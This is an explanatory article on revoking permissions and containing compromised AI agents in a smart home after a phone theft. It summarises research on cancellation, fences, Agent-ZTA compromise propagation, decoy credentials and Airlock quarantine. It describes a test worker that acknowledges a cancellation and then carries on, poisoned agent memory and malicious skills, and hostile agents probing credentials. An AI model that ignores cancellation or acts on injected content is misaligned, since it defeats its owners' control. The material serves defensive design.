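Cancelling a task may not stop it either. MCP and A2A both treat a cancellation as a request to the other agent, which may already have queued the work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested this with a small program whose worker acknowledged a cancellation and then carried on with the action. The action went through when the controller only cancelled the task, and also when the controller stopped issuing new permissions but the receiver checked nothing. The receiver rejected the action once it had a fence, which is a stored rule that the old permission no longer allows any action.

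In the household, each of the phone's grants could include a version number. After the theft, the user tells the hub to reject everything below version 5. The hub then rejects a queued heating order sent under a version 4 grant, even though the order has a valid signature and hasn't expired.

All 17 cases in the test suite gave the expected results, but they ran without any outside service. A calendar company would have to build the fence into its own system. If a receiver can't confirm its fence, Zhu and Wang's program reports the result as indeterminate, not successful. The user's recovery screen should also show an indeterminate result when a hub is offline.

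An offline hub may still be reachable over the home Wi-Fi, so a thief standing outside could control it with the stolen phone before it receives the gateway's notice of the theft. One remedy is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on regular proof that the agent above is still active. If the hub required the gateway to renew the phone's permission every hour, the thief would have at most an hour. However, her own phone would also lose control of the heating after an hour without internet.

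Longer chains also add delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a three-level chain, and some operations still went through while the revocation was spreading.

Cancelling every permission passed down from the phone can also cut off an agent that still has valid permission from someone else. For example, the hub may let the cloud agent control the heating because both she and her partner approved it. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link, so an agent with another valid source of permission can continue. The hub should then record that the cloud agent is acting on the partner's permission, because otherwise an order from the stolen phone could pass as one of his.

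Shared memory needs a separate check because none of these steps changes what the agents have stored. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that deleting a hostile email leaves any memory it created, and that replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place. Restoring a backup can bring both back. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack he describes, but the check takes little work if the notes file records which device wrote each entry. If the phone was stolen at 14:00, the user can start with the entries it wrote after that. If the phone had malware, she may not know when it arrived, so older entries and backups are suspect too.

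### How Agent-ZTA passes on news of a compromise

So far the user has had to contact every agent herself. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a way to pass news of a compromise along the chain of agents that handed permission to each other. It separates the permissions an agent received, *D*, from those it may use now, *E*. *E* can shrink when something goes wrong, but it can never exceed *D*.

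Suppose the phone gave the cloud agent permission to control the heating, and the cloud agent passed part of it to the hub agent. If the cloud agent is compromised, the hub agent's own credentials are still valid. Agent-ZTA would handle this roughly as follows:

1. An outside monitor reports that the cloud agent is compromised.
2. A trusted program checks who sent the report and how old it is, then records it.
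3. The owner's policy determines which agents and actions on this chain are affected. The news can travel down to the hub agent, which depends on the cloud agent, or up to the agent that gave the order.
4. The policy puts the affected branch of work into normal, restricted or "jail" mode. Jail mode allows only a short list of safe actions, or none.
5. The next time the hub agent asks to do something, an ordinary program checks the original permission, the recorded reports and the mode before it allows the action.

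Khan and Syed work through several cases. For the heating, with a policy under which the cloud agent's condition matters for changes but not for readings, they would look like this:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | The hub agent may read and change the temperature |
| The cloud agent's security has weakened | It may read the temperature but not change it |
| The record about the cloud agent is missing or too old | It may not change the temperature |
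| The hub agent itself has read hostile text | It may not make changes for this errand; other errands continue |
| An agent outside this chain has a problem | Nothing changes |

These are worked examples of the rules. Khan and Syed report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how quickly news of a compromise would spread or how many attacks Agent-ZTA would stop. It also doesn't detect compromises itself, and if the monitor misses one, the rules permit the attacker's orders. Agent-ZTA can't stop an action that has already begun, and jail mode limits only an agent's permissions, so containing the program requires a separate sandbox. The owner still has to decide which agent's condition matters for each action.

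### False alarms

Agent-ZTA refuses requests when information is missing, so a broken monitor could block the heating as effectively as an attacker. Mistaken reports would do the same. If the agents exchange 200 messages a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, there would be a false alarm about every five days. A real compromise might happen once in several years, so almost every alarm would be false.

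Even an alarm that seems certain can be wrong. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers left a decoy credential where intruding agents might find it, and the gateway cut off any agent that used it. Three hostile agents lost access the first time they tried the decoy, and the gateway denied their 58 later requests. But in another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy instead and also lost access.

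The response also determines how much healthy work stops. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) gave a smart-home planner a faulty schedule. An assistant read the schedule and controlled a lamp, while separate automation ran two other devices. An alert came either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it started work. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Response | Bad lamp commands, early alert | Bad lamp commands, late alert | Correct answers by the assistant, early alert | Automation commands, late alert |
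|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 | 13 | 45 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team that includes the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock's full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Airlock records which agent has read what, then stops only the agents that the faulty data has reached. After the late alert, it did no better here than stopping the whole team. After the early one, blocking the schedule alone preserved far more of the assistant's work. Airlock prevented the bad commands in both cases without stopping the automation, which matters because the person responding often can't tell which case applies. Zhan and colleagues assume that the alert is correct and that attackers don't try to evade the system, so the results don't cover false alarms.

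For a household, it seems sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After an uncertain alarm, the hub can hold the cloud agent's orders for one errand and ask the user, who can easily undo the hold. If she knows her phone is stolen, all eight steps are justified. The alarm shouldn't be able to remove devices by itself, because an attacker could then trigger it to lock her out.

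### Heating and locks that work by hand

A mistaken revocation is much less harmful if people can still run the house without agents. The rule that missing information means "no" should apply to orders from agents, not to someone adjusting the thermostat by hand. The thermostat needs its own buttons or dial, and a minimum temperature that it maintains without the hub, so that the pipes don't freeze while the owner fixes the problem with her cryptographic keys.

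The door should always open from the inside with the handle, even without power, because people may have to leave during a fire. From outside, it should stay locked when the hub fails and open with an ordinary key. If the user's phone is her only key, removing it from the system after a theft locks her out of her house. Leaving a metal key with a neighbour avoids this.

She can test all of this in a few minutes by switching off the router, the hub and the phones, then warming the house and locking and unlocking the door. When the hub comes back on, it should read the current thermostat setting and leave it unchanged. Otherwise it may apply an old command and undo a change her partner has just made by hand.
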